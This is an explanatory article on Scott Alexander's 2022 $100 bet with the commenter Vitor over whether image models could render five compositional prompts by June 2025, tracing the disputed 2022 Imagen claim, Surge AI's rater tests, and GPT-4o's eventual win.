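# Scott Alexander's 2022 bet with Vitor on whether image models could draw five compositional prompts

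## The disagreement and the terms of the bet, June 2022

In June 2022, OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model, an AI system that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Its pictures were often striking, but they often showed most of what the prompt named in the wrong arrangement. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought image models would soon overcome this problem. Vitor, who comments on the blog, disagreed, and they bet $100 on whether an image model could, in June 2025, draw at least three of five scenes with awkward combinations of elements. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 and then retracted the claim, but he eventually won, as he announced in his post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

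The disputed ability is compositionality, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, describes roughly as understanding or building wholes in terms of their parts. For an image model, that means relating the parts of a picture to each other as the prompt does. If the prompt describes an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick should be on the fox.

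### What DALL-E 2 got wrong

Alexander's simplest example, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, is a prompt for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on top of a green table. DALL-E 2 produced most of the colours and shapes and put the sphere on the cube more often than chance, but it did not get the whole arrangement right. Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose human raters later judged attempts at the bet, tried a prompt for a red cat on top of a blue dog beside a purple lake, with a black pig flying overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog or a flying pig, only one of the cats was red, and in two pictures the cat sat on the pig. Surge AI compared this to a "bag-of-words" model, which registers which words occur in a text but ignores their order, and so cannot distinguish a red cat on a blue dog from a blue cat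 on a red dog.

Alexander ran into the problem when a friend with early access to DALL-E 2 let him use it to design a set of twelve stained-glass windows on the virtues of rationality. The panel for scholarship was supposed to show Alexandra Elbakyan, the creator of the research-paper site Sci-Hub, in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. As he recounted on Astral Codex Ten, the model tended to draw a library with a stained-glass window in it, instead of a stained-glass picture of a library. None of those pictures included the key. Another result was half human and half raven.

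His diagnosis was that every object in a prompt pulls on the whole picture. When he put a moose next to the astronomer Tycho Brahe, Brahe began to look like Santa Claus; when he changed the moose to a reindeer, Brahe acquired a red and white cap. A model that works like this draws things the way they usually go together, which is fine for Charles Darwin studying finches and bad for anything odd. (This is why the prompts in the bet are so odd. A man in a top hat would test very little.)

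Alexander would not call these problems inherent to AI art. He guessed that a slightly better language model, the part of the system that interprets the prompt, would fix most of them, and that letting the system look at example pictures would fix the rest. He expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research".

### Vitor's objection

Vitor objected to that sentence in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Vitor thought DALL-E 2's mistakes came from a fundamental problem, its lack of an internal model of the world. Vitor saw the same problem in language models, which did well when a request left a lot of room for interpretation, as with poetry or fanciful stories, and badly when the parts had to fit together. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", Vitor wrote, and offered to bet on it. AI-complete is an informal term for a problem so hard that solving it would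 take general, human-level machine intelligence. If Vitor was right, better image models would produce prettier pictures but keep making mistakes like putting the lipstick on the wrong face.

Vitor also brought up Alexander's 2020 suggestion that language models would grow to 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) in about two years. Alexander answered that he had called the forecast irresponsible when he made it, and that models had in any case grown from 175 billion parameters to 10 trillion. Vitor looked into this and objected that the 10-trillion-parameter models were not dense networks like GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. In a dense network every parameter takes part in every computation, so the two kinds of count are not comparable. The dispute was a side issue for image models, but it was relevant to why Alexander was confident. He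 thought that almost all the flaws people had called proof of missing intelligence in GPT-3 had gone away in newer models, and that "you really do just need scale", meaning more parameters, data and computing power without a fundamentally new design.

### The argument from GPT-2 and GPT-3

Alexander laid out the evidence for this about a week after the stained-glass post, in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* on Astral Codex Ten. He described a cycle in which somebody releases an impressive AI, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then succeeds at them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

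Alexander based his view on two earlier rounds of this. In January 2020, Marcus had published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a speaker said they grew up in Mykonos, it had them claim to speak fluent Creole. Marcus took the failures as a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Alexander tried nine of the same prompts on an advanced version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strictly they were judged. He also tried a similar example alongside each, to make sure that OpenAI had not simply patched in the answers Marcus wanted. He blamed some of the remaining errors on the prompts' wording. The newer model still had a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, claim to speak fluent Spanish, which Alexander thought reasonable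 because Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English.

The second round used problems that the original GPT-3 had failed. In one, a person with a cold added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying the person was dead. In another, a dining table would not fit through a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half. In the newer version's answers, the person took a sip to check the taste, and the solution for the table was to remove its legs. Alexander gave the newer version four and a half out of six.

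This is decent evidence that those particular failures were temporary, which is most of what Alexander needed for a bet. It is weaker evidence about the effect of scale. Marcus had picked the prompts because the older models failed on them, so the newer model could hardly have scored lower, and Alexander did the grading himself. He called the newer GPT-3 bigger but gave no size for it, so his comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of changes in training. The evidence also all concerned text. Alexander extended it to pictures by analogy, which he more or less admitted when he called himself "a dumb pattern-matcher" who could only hope the future would resemble the past.

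Alexander also acknowledged that fixing a program's mistakes need not make it intelligent. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA restarted the conversation whenever a user typed "Hello" halfway through. Someone could fix that, and ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence. Alexander wrote that Marcus might therefore be right that GPT models lacked something essential, even though none of Marcus's examples had captured it. For images, he predicted that within "a year or two" OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger, otherwise basically the same, and able to solve all of these problems.

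### The terms

Alexander's first offer was narrower than the final bet. He proposed $100 that an AI would draw the stained-glass woman, library, raven and key before 2025. He chose that date because it was later than his own estimate of a "few months" and probably earlier than the arrival of general AI, which was Vitor's implied date. Vitor wanted to think about whether one picture tested the core issue. A little later he accepted, on condition that they widen the test to three out of five similarly complex prompts, in different domains and with different ways of stacking concepts. For the prompts, he suggested off the cuff two interacting objects, each with two relevant properties.

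Alexander then wrote the five prompts, each combining a medium, a figure, a place and a relation between things, as in "A 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". The relations below are in his words.

| Prompt | Medium | Place | Figure and relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | stained glass picture | library | a woman with a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth |
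| Cat | oil painting | factory | a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat |
| Llama | digital art picture | desert | a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail |
| Fox | 3D render | space | an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick |
| Farmer | pixel art | cathedral | a farmer holding a red basketball |

The five prompts differ in compositional complexity. In the raven prompt, the key's position depends on the raven's, which depends on the woman's. The cat, llama and fox prompts each attach something to an animal that would more naturally be somewhere else or not in the picture at all. The farmer prompt mainly requires an unusual place and an unusual colour. None of the five quite matches Vitor's suggestion of two objects with two properties each.

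On 1 June 2025, the two would give all five prompts to the best image model available, as judged by Alexander. They would generate ten images per prompt, because DALL-E 2 produced ten at a time. A prompt would pass if at least one of its ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Alexander would win if at least three prompts passed; otherwise, Vitor would win. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on the blog whoever won.

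If the two disagreed, the judge would be Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose work on scaling Alexander had recommended to his readers. If Gwern declined, Cassander would judge, and if Cassander declined too, they would work something out. If neither party could use the best model or find someone willing to run the prompts, they would look at the developers' public demonstrations, which Alexander called rigged, and see whether they could agree that one side was obviously right. If they couldn't agree, neither would pay.

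Alexander stood to win $100, the amount given in both his comment setting out the terms and his account of the settlement in 2025. Surge AI, writing about the bet later in 2022, put his possible winnings at $3,000 without explaining the figure.

DALL-E 2 scored zero out of five. Most of its images included the requested elements but combined them in the most likely way instead of as the prompt described. For example, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. One image fused the fox and the astronaut into a single creature. The closest was an image of a farmer in front of a cathedral. Alexander said he would have passed it if he were being kind, but he marked it as a failure because the farmer was supposed to be in the cathedral.

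### How strict the pass rule was

The rule is hard on each image and easy on the model. Suppose that every image, whatever the prompt, is fully correct with the same probability p, independently of the others. A prompt then fails only if all ten images fail, so it passes with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)^10

and the chance of at least three passes in five is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

| Chance that one image is correct | Chance that a prompt passes | Chance of winning the bet |
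|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

With ten images per prompt, a model that got the scene wrong more than nine times in ten could still have even odds of meeting the terms of the bet. With only one image per prompt, a model that got the scene right 10% of the time would meet them less than 1% of the time.

The requirement that an image be perfect, however, makes the bet harder to win. Each prompt has about five details to get right. The cat prompt, for example, calls for an oil painting, a man, a factory, the man looking at the cat, and a hat on the cat. A fairly modest gain in accuracy on these details could change the likely outcome. If a model got each detail right independently 46% of the time, about 2% of its images would be perfect and Alexander would probably lose. At 63%, about 10% would be perfect and he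 would probably win.

Treating the chances as equal and independent is a fairly big simplification, because failures tend to cluster. A model that has not learned to put bells on tails will probably miss all ten llama images, however well it draws deserts. Clustering can change the odds of winning considerably. A model that is right 6% of the time on every prompt wins about 43% of the time. A model that is right 10% of the time on three prompts and never on the other two has the same average, but wins about 28% of the time.

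### What the terms left open

Readers first noticed the grammar. One asked at the time whether a man in the top hat would count, or an astronaut in the lipstick, or a child with a tail, since the sentences permit all of these. Top hats appear in pictures more often on men than on cats, so accepting the man would let a model pass by following the common pattern, which the prompt was meant to catch. The written terms never settled the question, though most people seem to have read the prompt as Alexander intended. When Surge AI put it to its raters in January 2024, most of them placed the hat on the cat.

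The terms also didn't define how strictly an image had to match "every particular". An image might have the right objects in the right relation but look more like an illustration than an oil painting. A basketball can be somewhere between orange and red, and it's unclear what would make a farmer recognisable as one inside a cathedral. Alexander's hesitation over the farmer outside the cathedral shows how much would depend on the judge's mood, and the terms addressed this only by naming a judge. They made no provision for a model that refused to draw people, and robots soon had to replace the people in the prompts.

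The last gap was that all five prompts were public from the start, and the terms did not require testing the models on any new ones. In September 2022 a reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that AI engineers, many of whom read the blog, might have been checking their models against these exact sentences. Another reader doubted that anyone would add lipstick-wearing foxes to the training data because of a bet between bloggers, and pointed out that trying a new prompt of similar complexity would reveal it if they had.

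## The September 2022 claim of victory with Google Imagen

Alexander had the prompts run in 2022 instead of waiting until June 2025. Between May and August 2022, companies announced four newer text-to-image models: Google's Imagen and Parti, then Midjourney and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Google did not let outsiders use its two models, so Alexander asked in *Open Thread 237*, one of his blog's weekly discussion posts, for any reader who could run prompts on Parti or Imagen to contact him. A reader who worked at Google got the company's permission, ran the prompts, and sent him ten images for each.

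In September Alexander published the results on Astral Codex Ten and announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months. By his count, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none of the five prompts, Parti passed two and Imagen passed three. Parti also got a third prompt right, but on the eleventh image, one more than the terms allowed. He forgot to test Midjourney, but a reader with a subscription reported that it failed all five.

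Alexander passed Imagen on the cat, llama and farmer prompts. He failed it on the raven prompt, although he thought it did better than DALL-E 2 at making the picture itself look like stained glass. He also failed it on the fox prompt, but gave it some credit for associating the lipstick with the fox. The farmer was the weakest pass, based on one picture of a robot in "a little hat", which he took as "sort of an attempt" at a robot farmer.

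Alexander claimed that Imagen had improved enough to win the bet, not that it had mastered compositionality. He called this "some evidence" that scaling and normal progress were enough for further gains. He also thought Imagen had probably been this good before he and Vitor made the bet, since Google had announced it in May and he had needed three months to find someone to run his prompts. Google could have changed the model in the meantime, but if he was right, the three months in his headline measured how long he took to get access rather than how fast the models improved.

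### Robots in place of people

Google did not allow Imagen to depict people, for what Alexander called trust-and-safety reasons, so he replaced the people in the prompts with robots. The cat prompt, for example, now described a robot in a factory looking at the cat. Google's filter still flagged a surprising number of the prompts.

Some Astral Codex Ten commenters thought that replacing the man with a robot made the cat prompt easier. Top hats appear in pictures much more often on men than on robots, so a model that simply followed the usual pattern would be less likely to put the hat on the robot instead of the cat. If so, Imagen could have passed without relating the words of the prompt any better than DALL-E 2 did.

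A few readers tried to check whether the robot made the prompt easier. One generated eight images of the robot version with DALL-E, and the robot wore the hat in all eight. Another used DALL-E mini, a much less sophisticated public model, and split the prompt into short sentences that made it clear the cat wore the hat. Two of nine pictures were correct when the prompt had a robot, but when it had a man, the man wore the hat in all nine. These samples are tiny, but the robot may have helped a bit. It probably doesn't explain Imagen's success with the cat, because DALL-E was also given a robot and still got the hat wrong.

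Alexander argued that the change made the farmer prompt harder, because it now required a single figure that looked like both a robot and a farmer, and pictures of robot farmers are rare. He was therefore "prepared to give it a break", reasoning that Imagen would have drawn farmers as well as it drew robots if he had only asked for farmers. This is plausible, but it means passing the model for a picture nobody had seen. It also excuses only the missing farmer, and the prompt required a cathedral and a red basketball as well. Alexander had been much stricter with DALL-E 2, whose picture he failed because the farmer stood outside the cathedral.

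Readers disagreed about whether Alexander should be allowed to change the prompts. One thought a different prompt should be an automatic failure, because it gave him too many ways to reach the result he wanted. Another said that in Vitor's place they would have accepted the robot in the cathedral, since nobody had foreseen the ban on depicting people.

In 2025, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that "we agreed that robots could stand in for humans". The June 2022 terms include no such agreement. In his September post, Alexander called the robot a "not-in-the-original-bet demand" and introduced the change together with the results, without saying whether Vitor had agreed to it beforehand.

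Readers also disputed the llama pass. None of the pictures clearly showed a bell hanging from the tail. The closest was a small object near the llama's rump, which one reader described as a little pyramid. Another pointed out that the llama in that picture was itself partly robotic, the same kind of mixing between elements that had led to the bet. One reader gave Imagen perhaps 1.5 out of five, counting the cat as a pass, the llama as borderline and the farmer as a clear failure. Another gave it one but was very optimistic that a model would soon reach three. A third, who also gave it 1.5, would have bet heavily on Alexander winning by 2025 to almost everyone's satisfaction. A commenter who identified himself as Emad from Stability AI expected five out of five within three to six months.

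### What Surge AI's raters saw

Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, then had the company's raters judge the pictures. Surge AI sells human evaluation to AI developers, so this was also a chance to promote its product, but it replaced a single judge who had a stake in the bet with a panel that had no part in it.

Surge first showed raters the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the sample of guesses it published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox. The raters put the llama's bell around its neck or on its snout. They saw the raven on the robot's head and described the intended key as a cane, an umbrella or a donut in the robot's hand. For the farmer prompt, they described a robot with an orange basketball, and one said it was also carrying a sword. No one mentioned a farmer or a cathedral.

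This is a harsh test, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. Nobody mentioned a factory in the cat picture either, and one rater thought it showed a talent-show stage. But the test removes a bias that affected Alexander's scoring. He had written the prompts, and someone who has just read the word "factory" is more likely to see a factory in an ambiguous background.

Next, Surge showed ten raters each image with its prompt and asked whether the image was accurate. Nine accepted the best cat picture, and seven accepted each of two other cat pictures. The rater who rejected the best one thought it looked like neither an oil painting nor a factory. Five accepted the best llama picture. The other five objected that the globe on the llama's rump might not be a bell, that the robot might be holding it, or that the rider looked more like a teenager than a child.

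| Prompt | Alexander | Surge raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | Fail | Fail: raven not on the shoulder, no key in its mouth |
| Cat | Pass | Pass: 9 of 10 accepted the best image |
| Llama | Pass | Split: 5 of 10 accepted the best image |
| Fox | Fail | Fail: no rater accepted any image |
| Farmer | Pass | Fail: no rater saw a farmer |

Surge concluded that only the cat prompt clearly met the terms and that the llama depended on what counts as a "bell on its tail". The raters split five to five on the llama, but with only ten raters, the share accepting the picture in a larger panel could have been anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. This doesn't matter much for the bet, because Imagen would have had only two passes even with the llama. Alexander's claim therefore depended on the farmer, where the raters were least divided. They didn't think the robot was inside a cathedral, and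 they thought most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Alexander's allowance for robots would not have fixed either problem.

The raters also disagreed with Alexander about the fox. He had credited Imagen with progress on the lipstick, but they couldn't see any. Surge acknowledged that he might have had higher-resolution images in which it was visible.

Finally, Surge generated DALL-E 2 images for the same prompts and asked twenty raters which model was more accurate, without telling them which was which. The raters preferred Imagen on the raven, llama and cat prompts and DALL-E 2 on the fox and farmer prompts, though only slightly on the cat and farmer. Some of DALL-E 2's foxes did wear lipstick, and its robots had plants and other signs of a farm around them. On the raven prompt, DALL-E 2 turned the robot into a raven.

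I find this the most awkward result for Alexander's larger claim, as would anyone who takes his 3–0 score at face value. The raters saw a modest difference between the two models, and on one of the three prompts he had passed, they slightly preferred the model he had scored zero. The ratings don't measure compositionality alone, though, because some raters gave credit for style, and on the cat prompt some were unsure whether the robot or the cat was supposed to wear the hat. One wrote that DALL-E 2 would be much better if the hat belonged on the robot, which fits with the reader's eight failed images.

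### How much five prompts could show

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, attacked the claim in the week Alexander made it, mostly on statistical grounds. He thought five prompts were far too few, and that allowing ten tries at each biased the test in the models' favor. He also objected that Alexander had tested several models and based his conclusion on the best result, which makes a lucky success more likely. (Marcus counted five models, but Alexander had results for four.) He asked why Alexander had made up his own test when researchers had already published Winoground, a much larger one in which a system must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order.

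Marcus compared the result to flipping a penny five times. This is too harsh in one respect, because a penny comes up heads half the time, while a picture almost never shows a cat in a top hat by accident. A more useful comparison is with a model that gets 2% of its images fully correct, whatever the prompt. Such a model has about a 5% chance of passing three or more prompts but a 64% chance of passing at least one. Three passes would therefore have been decent evidence that Imagen was better than this, but a single pass is hardly any evidence.

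The number of good cat pictures is more informative. Most raters accepted three of Imagen's ten, and a model that is right 2% of the time would get three right in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten. Imagen could apparently put a top hat on a cat fairly reliably, but that doesn't show it could put a bell on a llama's tail.

Marcus also accused Google of giving exclusive access to a friendly writer while ignoring requests from him and from Tristan Thrush, Winoground's lead author. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 242* that Google had not "snookered" him. He said that he had gone around begging for someone to run the prompts and that any fault was his own. He had shown four of the ten images for each prompt, and he said the other six did not change much. He accepted that Marcus had made useful points about how sure to be after five examples, but he maintained that they were "some evidence"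 and did not yet withdraw his claim to have won.

### Whether an early pass could settle the bet

Even if everyone had agreed that Imagen passed three prompts, it's doubtful that this would have won the bet. The terms set the test for 1 June 2025 and didn't provide for an earlier one. But Alexander treated the date as a deadline. In September he described the bet as being about whether AIs could pass the test "by 2025", and Surge described it the same way.

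There is a reasonable case for his reading. Vitor had predicted that the problem was about as hard as general intelligence, and a clear success in 2022 would have refuted that just as well as one in 2025. It would also have nearly settled the bet, since the best model of 2025 was unlikely to be worse than Imagen.

But this only works for a clear success. A fairly weak model can pass by luck, and if the date is treated as a deadline, Alexander can try as often as he likes before it, while Vitor can't win until it passes. A model that gets 5% of its images right has about a 32% chance of meeting the terms in one test, but if Alexander could test four such models and stop at the first success, his chance would be about 79%. The fixed date protected Vitor from this. Vitor could have waived that protection and conceded early, but Alexander's post reports neither a concession nor a ruling from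 Gwern, the agreed judge.

About three weeks after his reply to Marcus, Alexander retracted the claim in *Open Thread 245*, writing that most of the people Chen had surveyed thought one or two of the prompts matched, "rather than the 3 I claimed". He said the bet was presumably still on and apologised to "Vitor and others". He also added the claim to his *Mistakes* page, a public list of things he had got significantly wrong, in an entry dated 8 October 2022.

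Alexander retracted only the scoring. He did not retract his use of robots in the prompts or his view that he could win early, and he wrote that he would revisit the question "sometime in or before 2025". By 2025 he remembered this slightly differently, as an agreement to "wait out the full length of the bet".

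## The later tests and the settlement, January 2024 to July 2025

The next careful test of the bet came out of the yearly forecasting contest on Alexander's blog. One question for 2023 was whether an image model would win the bet that year, with Edwin Chen of Surge AI as the judge. To answer it, Chen's raters returned to the five prompts in January 2024 with newer pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and from Midjourney. Both models would draw people, so the prompts no longer needed robots instead.

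### Surge AI's second test

Surge generated ten images per prompt with each model and asked five raters how accurate each image was. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 had passed two prompts, one fewer than Alexander needed. Midjourney had passed none, and none of its 50 images were correct.

| Prompt | DALL-E 3: correct images out of ten | What went wrong with DALL-E 3 | What went wrong in the Midjourney samples |
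|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 0 | No key anywhere on the raven | No key |
| Cat | 9 | One cat without a top hat | No cat in a top hat; several men merged with their cats |
| Llama | 0 | Bell never on the tail or close to it | No bells |
| Fox | 0 | Fox not quite held, or not quite in lipstick | No lipstick; most foxes merged with the astronaut |
| Farmer | 2 | Most basketballs more orange than red | No real farmer; most basketballs not in anyone's hands |

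Midjourney made the same kind of mistake that DALL-E 2 had made in 2022. In one of its farmer pictures, the sun and the tree roots were basketballs.

DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 images right, or 22%, and nine of the 11 were cats. If it had been right 22% of the time on every prompt, Alexander would have had a better than 99% chance of winning under the pass rule. He lost because the successes were nearly all on one prompt. DALL-E 3 could put a top hat on a cat almost every time but could not put a bell on a llama's tail at all, although the two tasks look about equally hard. So it's a bit misleading to treat a model's "compositionality" in early 2024 as one skill with one level.

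The fox prompt decided the result, since a third pass would have satisfied the terms. Two of the ten images came close. In one, the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but it was unclear whether the red thing at its mouth was lipstick. Chen expected people to dispute both rulings, so Surge AI showed the two images to workers who write detailed image prompts for a living, without telling them what the prompt was.

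Surge published two typical descriptions of each picture. Both people who described the first said the fox was floating, and one mentioned the lipstick. Both people who described the second said the astronaut was holding the fox, but one thought the fox had a cherry popping out of its mouth and the other thought it was sticking out its tongue.

This is better evidence than the blind descriptions of 2022, in which raters often left a detail out. Here they named something else, a cherry instead of lipstick and floating instead of being held. Surge chose which descriptions to print, but Alexander later looked at the first picture himself and agreed that the astronaut "wasn't exactly holding" the fox.

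Still, DALL-E 3 had drawn each half of the scene correctly once, so its true success rate on the fox was probably not zero. A model that draws the fox correctly 10% of the time will fail on all of its first ten images about a third of the time. Another ten images would quite possibly have included a correct one and raised the number of passes from two to three. More tries seem much less likely to have helped with the raven and the llama, where no image came close.

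### What forecasters had expected

Chen's ruling settled the contest question but left the bet open. The forecasting site Metaculus had a question on the bet, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), which opened on 22 December 2022, closed at the end of 2023, and resolved No in January 2024. The closed question shows a community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters, which is presumably where the forecast stood at closing.

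The 62% that Astral Codex Ten cited in 2025 comes from a different site, Manifold, where people trade on questions with play money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the price in *2023 prediction evaluations* around the turn of the year, while people were waiting for Chen. The price had been higher in February 2023, when Mowshowitz bet against a win by accepting another trader's standing offer at 71%.

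Mowshowitz bet against a win mainly because of the judge, writing "Always know your judge". He agreed with Chen that Imagen had not won in 2022, but he thought Chen's standard was stricter than the terms. In his view, Chen was asking whether a person could work out the prompt from the picture, a harder test than whether the picture matches the prompt.

Before the ruling, Mowshowitz also made two pictures per prompt with DALL-E 3. He counted one clear pass, one that could go either way, one that more tries might fix, and two that seemed hopeless. He didn't say which prompts these were, but his results are close to Surge's, which used five times as many images. In Surge's test, the cat was a near-certain pass, the farmer was marginal, the fox almost passed, and the other two prompts clearly failed. The similarity makes it hard to attribute the result to Surge's strictness alone. A lenient judge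 could have passed the fox, but DALL-E 3 would then have won with the minimum of three prompts.

Some traders did blame the judge. Alexander described the reaction on the prediction markets as outraged, quoting one comment that asked, "Are you kidding me?" and another that asked whether Chen was an asshole and answered that he clearly was. They had fair warning, since the question made Chen's satisfaction the test and everyone could read how he had judged Imagen. Metaculus was more accurate than Manifold across the whole 2023 contest. Its forecasts beat 99.5% of the entrants and Manifold's beat 89%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* On this question, though, Metaculus's 90% was further from the truth than Manifold's 62%. Forecasters on both sites seem to have paid more attention to how fast the pictures were improving than to which details were still missing.

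Surge itself still expected Alexander to win by 2025.

### Imagen 3 in late 2024

The first report of a pass after that came in September 2024, when a user called askwho said on a Discord server that Google's Imagen had met the terms. The user thought the model was Imagen 2, but Alexander guessed from the date that it was Imagen 3. Nobody could check the claim because askwho had not published the pictures and could not remember all the details.

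In December 2024 someone else ran the prompts on Imagen 3 and published the results, with four images per prompt instead of ten. Google's filter blocked at least one of the cat pictures. The tester counted four passes out of five, with only the raven failing. Alexander later scored the same images and counted three passes.

Alexander and the tester disagreed about the fox. Alexander saw no lipstick on it, while the tester passed it and admired the rendering. Both marked the raven as a failure. The tester thought the model had put the scene together wrongly in several ways, and Alexander objected that the picture wasn't stained glass. Both passed the llama. By the tester's count, its bell was on its tail in three of the four pictures, something no earlier model had clearly managed.

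On either count, Imagen 3 passed enough prompts. A prompt that passes within four tries would also have passed within ten, so the small number of images doesn't weaken the result. If Alexander had still treated June 2025 as a deadline, as he did in 2022, he could have claimed victory again.

Alexander's own score was three, the minimum needed to win. He had given the first Imagen the same score, and outside judges had then rejected two of the three passes. He wanted Chen to confirm the new result but couldn't reach him. The terms named Gwern as the judge, but Chen had become the judge in practice by doing two evaluations, and the December tester thought Chen was the official one. Without a grader, Alexander decided to wait for the agreed date.

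### GPT-4o and Gwern's ruling

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the five prompts for Alexander on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that generated images in ChatGPT at the time. Alexander gave its release date as May 2025, which is probably a mistake. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and added the image generation used here in March 2025.

Alexander scored the result five out of five when he announced it on Astral Codex Ten on 8 July. The raven had the key in its mouth, the llama had the bell on its tail, and the fox wore the lipstick and sat in the astronaut's arms. According to Alexander, the model got every prompt right on the first try, though the terms allowed ten attempts at each.

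Five first-try successes are much stronger evidence than five passes under the bet's rule. A model that is right 20% of the time would usually pass most of the prompts with ten tries each, but would get all five on the first try only about once in 3,000 attempts. Even a model that is right half the time would do it only about 3% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore probably getting well over half of such pictures right. One reader commented that he had run the same prompts a few weeks earlier and got very similar images, which makes a lucky batch less likely.

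The result also changed Alexander's opinion of the earlier models. He now thought the judges had been right to reject them, because the models had been "sort of blundering about" and getting some pictures right by coincidence. In his 2022 retraction, he had only accepted the raters' count.

Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". He discussed only one detail, the colour of the farmer's basketball, which had also troubled Surge's raters in 2022 and 2024. GPT-4o's pictures tend to have a yellowish cast, and a red ball under yellow light looks somewhat orange. Gwern was willing to call it red because of colour constancy, people's tendency to allow for lighting when they judge an object's colour. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed. One called the ball obviously orange and argued that a human artist, knowing that basketballs are normally orange, would have made it unmistakably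 red.

Other readers had doubts about the stained glass. In a real window, strips of metal hold the pieces of glass together, so the dark lines have to join up. One reader pointed out that in GPT-4o's picture they often didn't, especially around the woman's face. He also doubted the fox, which lacked a proper snout, but he accepted the basketball and suggested a score of four. Another reader found the picture only half convincing as stained glass and noticed an old-fashioned window in it. The window was a small remnant of the trouble with stained-glass libraries that had started the argument in 2022. The objection wasn't frivolous, since Alexander failed Imagen 3's raven on similar grounds in the same announcement.

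One reader also complained that nothing in the cat picture identified the setting as a factory. When someone pointed to the pipes and a large wheel, he replied that it looked more like an old boiler room and that it had too many pipe flanges, in places where they would make no sense.

These objections did not put the result in doubt. Alexander needed only three of the five prompts, so a judge would have had to accept objections to at least three pictures to reverse the verdict, and the readers who objected generally did so to only one or two. In 2022, by contrast, Alexander's claim had failed once people looked closely at the farmer. The reader who complained about the factory agreed that Alexander had won, and Marcus, who attacked the announcement the next day, granted that he had won on the specifics.

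### Vitor's concession and Alexander's apology

Alexander ended his announcement by telling Vitor to email him about the $100. Vitor replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, conceding the bet and explaining at some length how unpleasant it had been.

Vitor's main complaint was that Alexander had announced victory in September 2022 without asking whether he agreed with the scoring. Vitor had no blog or company, and he "just woke up one day" to hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over. He found it hard to push back, so he reacted mildly at first and focused on working out whether he had misjudged the pictures. When Alexander retracted the claim, Vitor felt that the apology had gone to famous people and not to him. He told himself at the time that it was no big deal, but he grew more bitter about it later. He had expected Alexander to treat him as a peer for this one bet, and he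 came to feel that he had been a prop for producing blog posts. He didn't think Alexander had meant it that way, but he asked Alexander to be more careful about the difference in power between him and his readers.

Vitor also denied the announcement's claim that he had agreed to let robots stand in for people. He replied that this was something Alexander "just did".

He was wrong about one detail, since Alexander's 2022 retraction did include the words "Sorry to Vitor and others". But the complaint doesn't depend on that half-sentence in a public post, which apologised for a claim that Alexander should have discussed with Vitor before publishing it. Alexander had also just repeated the mistake by obtaining Gwern's ruling and announcing the final result before he heard from Vitor. Under the terms, Gwern was supposed to judge only if the two of them disagreed, and they turned out not to.

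Vitor thought the terms of the bet had pointed in the right direction but the prompts had been a bit too easy. He accepted that he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", because it had taken many rounds of new models to get these one-line prompts right. He wrote that he would have won with a two-year limit. He also maintained that the underlying problem remained.

He is probably right about the two years. Nobody seems to have run a full test in June 2024, but the best model Surge had tried five months earlier passed two prompts, and the first report of a pass came that September. It would have been close, though. DALL-E 3 missed a third pass because of one fox, and with Gwern judging a fresh set of ten images, Alexander would have had some chance even then. The result at three years was also fairly close. GPT-4o's image generation was only about two months old when the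 bet came due, and without it Alexander would have had to rely on something like Imagen 3 and its disputed three or four passes. One reader of the announcement tried the prompts on FLUX.1, another well-regarded model from August 2024, and said it failed nearly all of them.

Alexander replied to the complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, about a week after the announcement. He listed what he had done without consulting Vitor: he had shifted the terms slightly to deal with the models' limitations, claimed victory early, retracted the claim, apologised, and then claimed victory again. He wrote that Vitor was right to call this bad behaviour. He said he had been so excited about working things out about AI that he forgot this was "a real bet against a real person", and he apologised. He also gave up his earlier statement that they had agreed on the robots, by including the change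 of terms among the things he had done alone.

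## Whether winning the bet showed that image models handle composition

Alexander thought the win showed much more than GPT-4o's ability to draw five odd pictures. His announcement on Astral Codex Ten opens by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality by June 2025". The 2022 terms required three scenes out of five and did not mention mastery.

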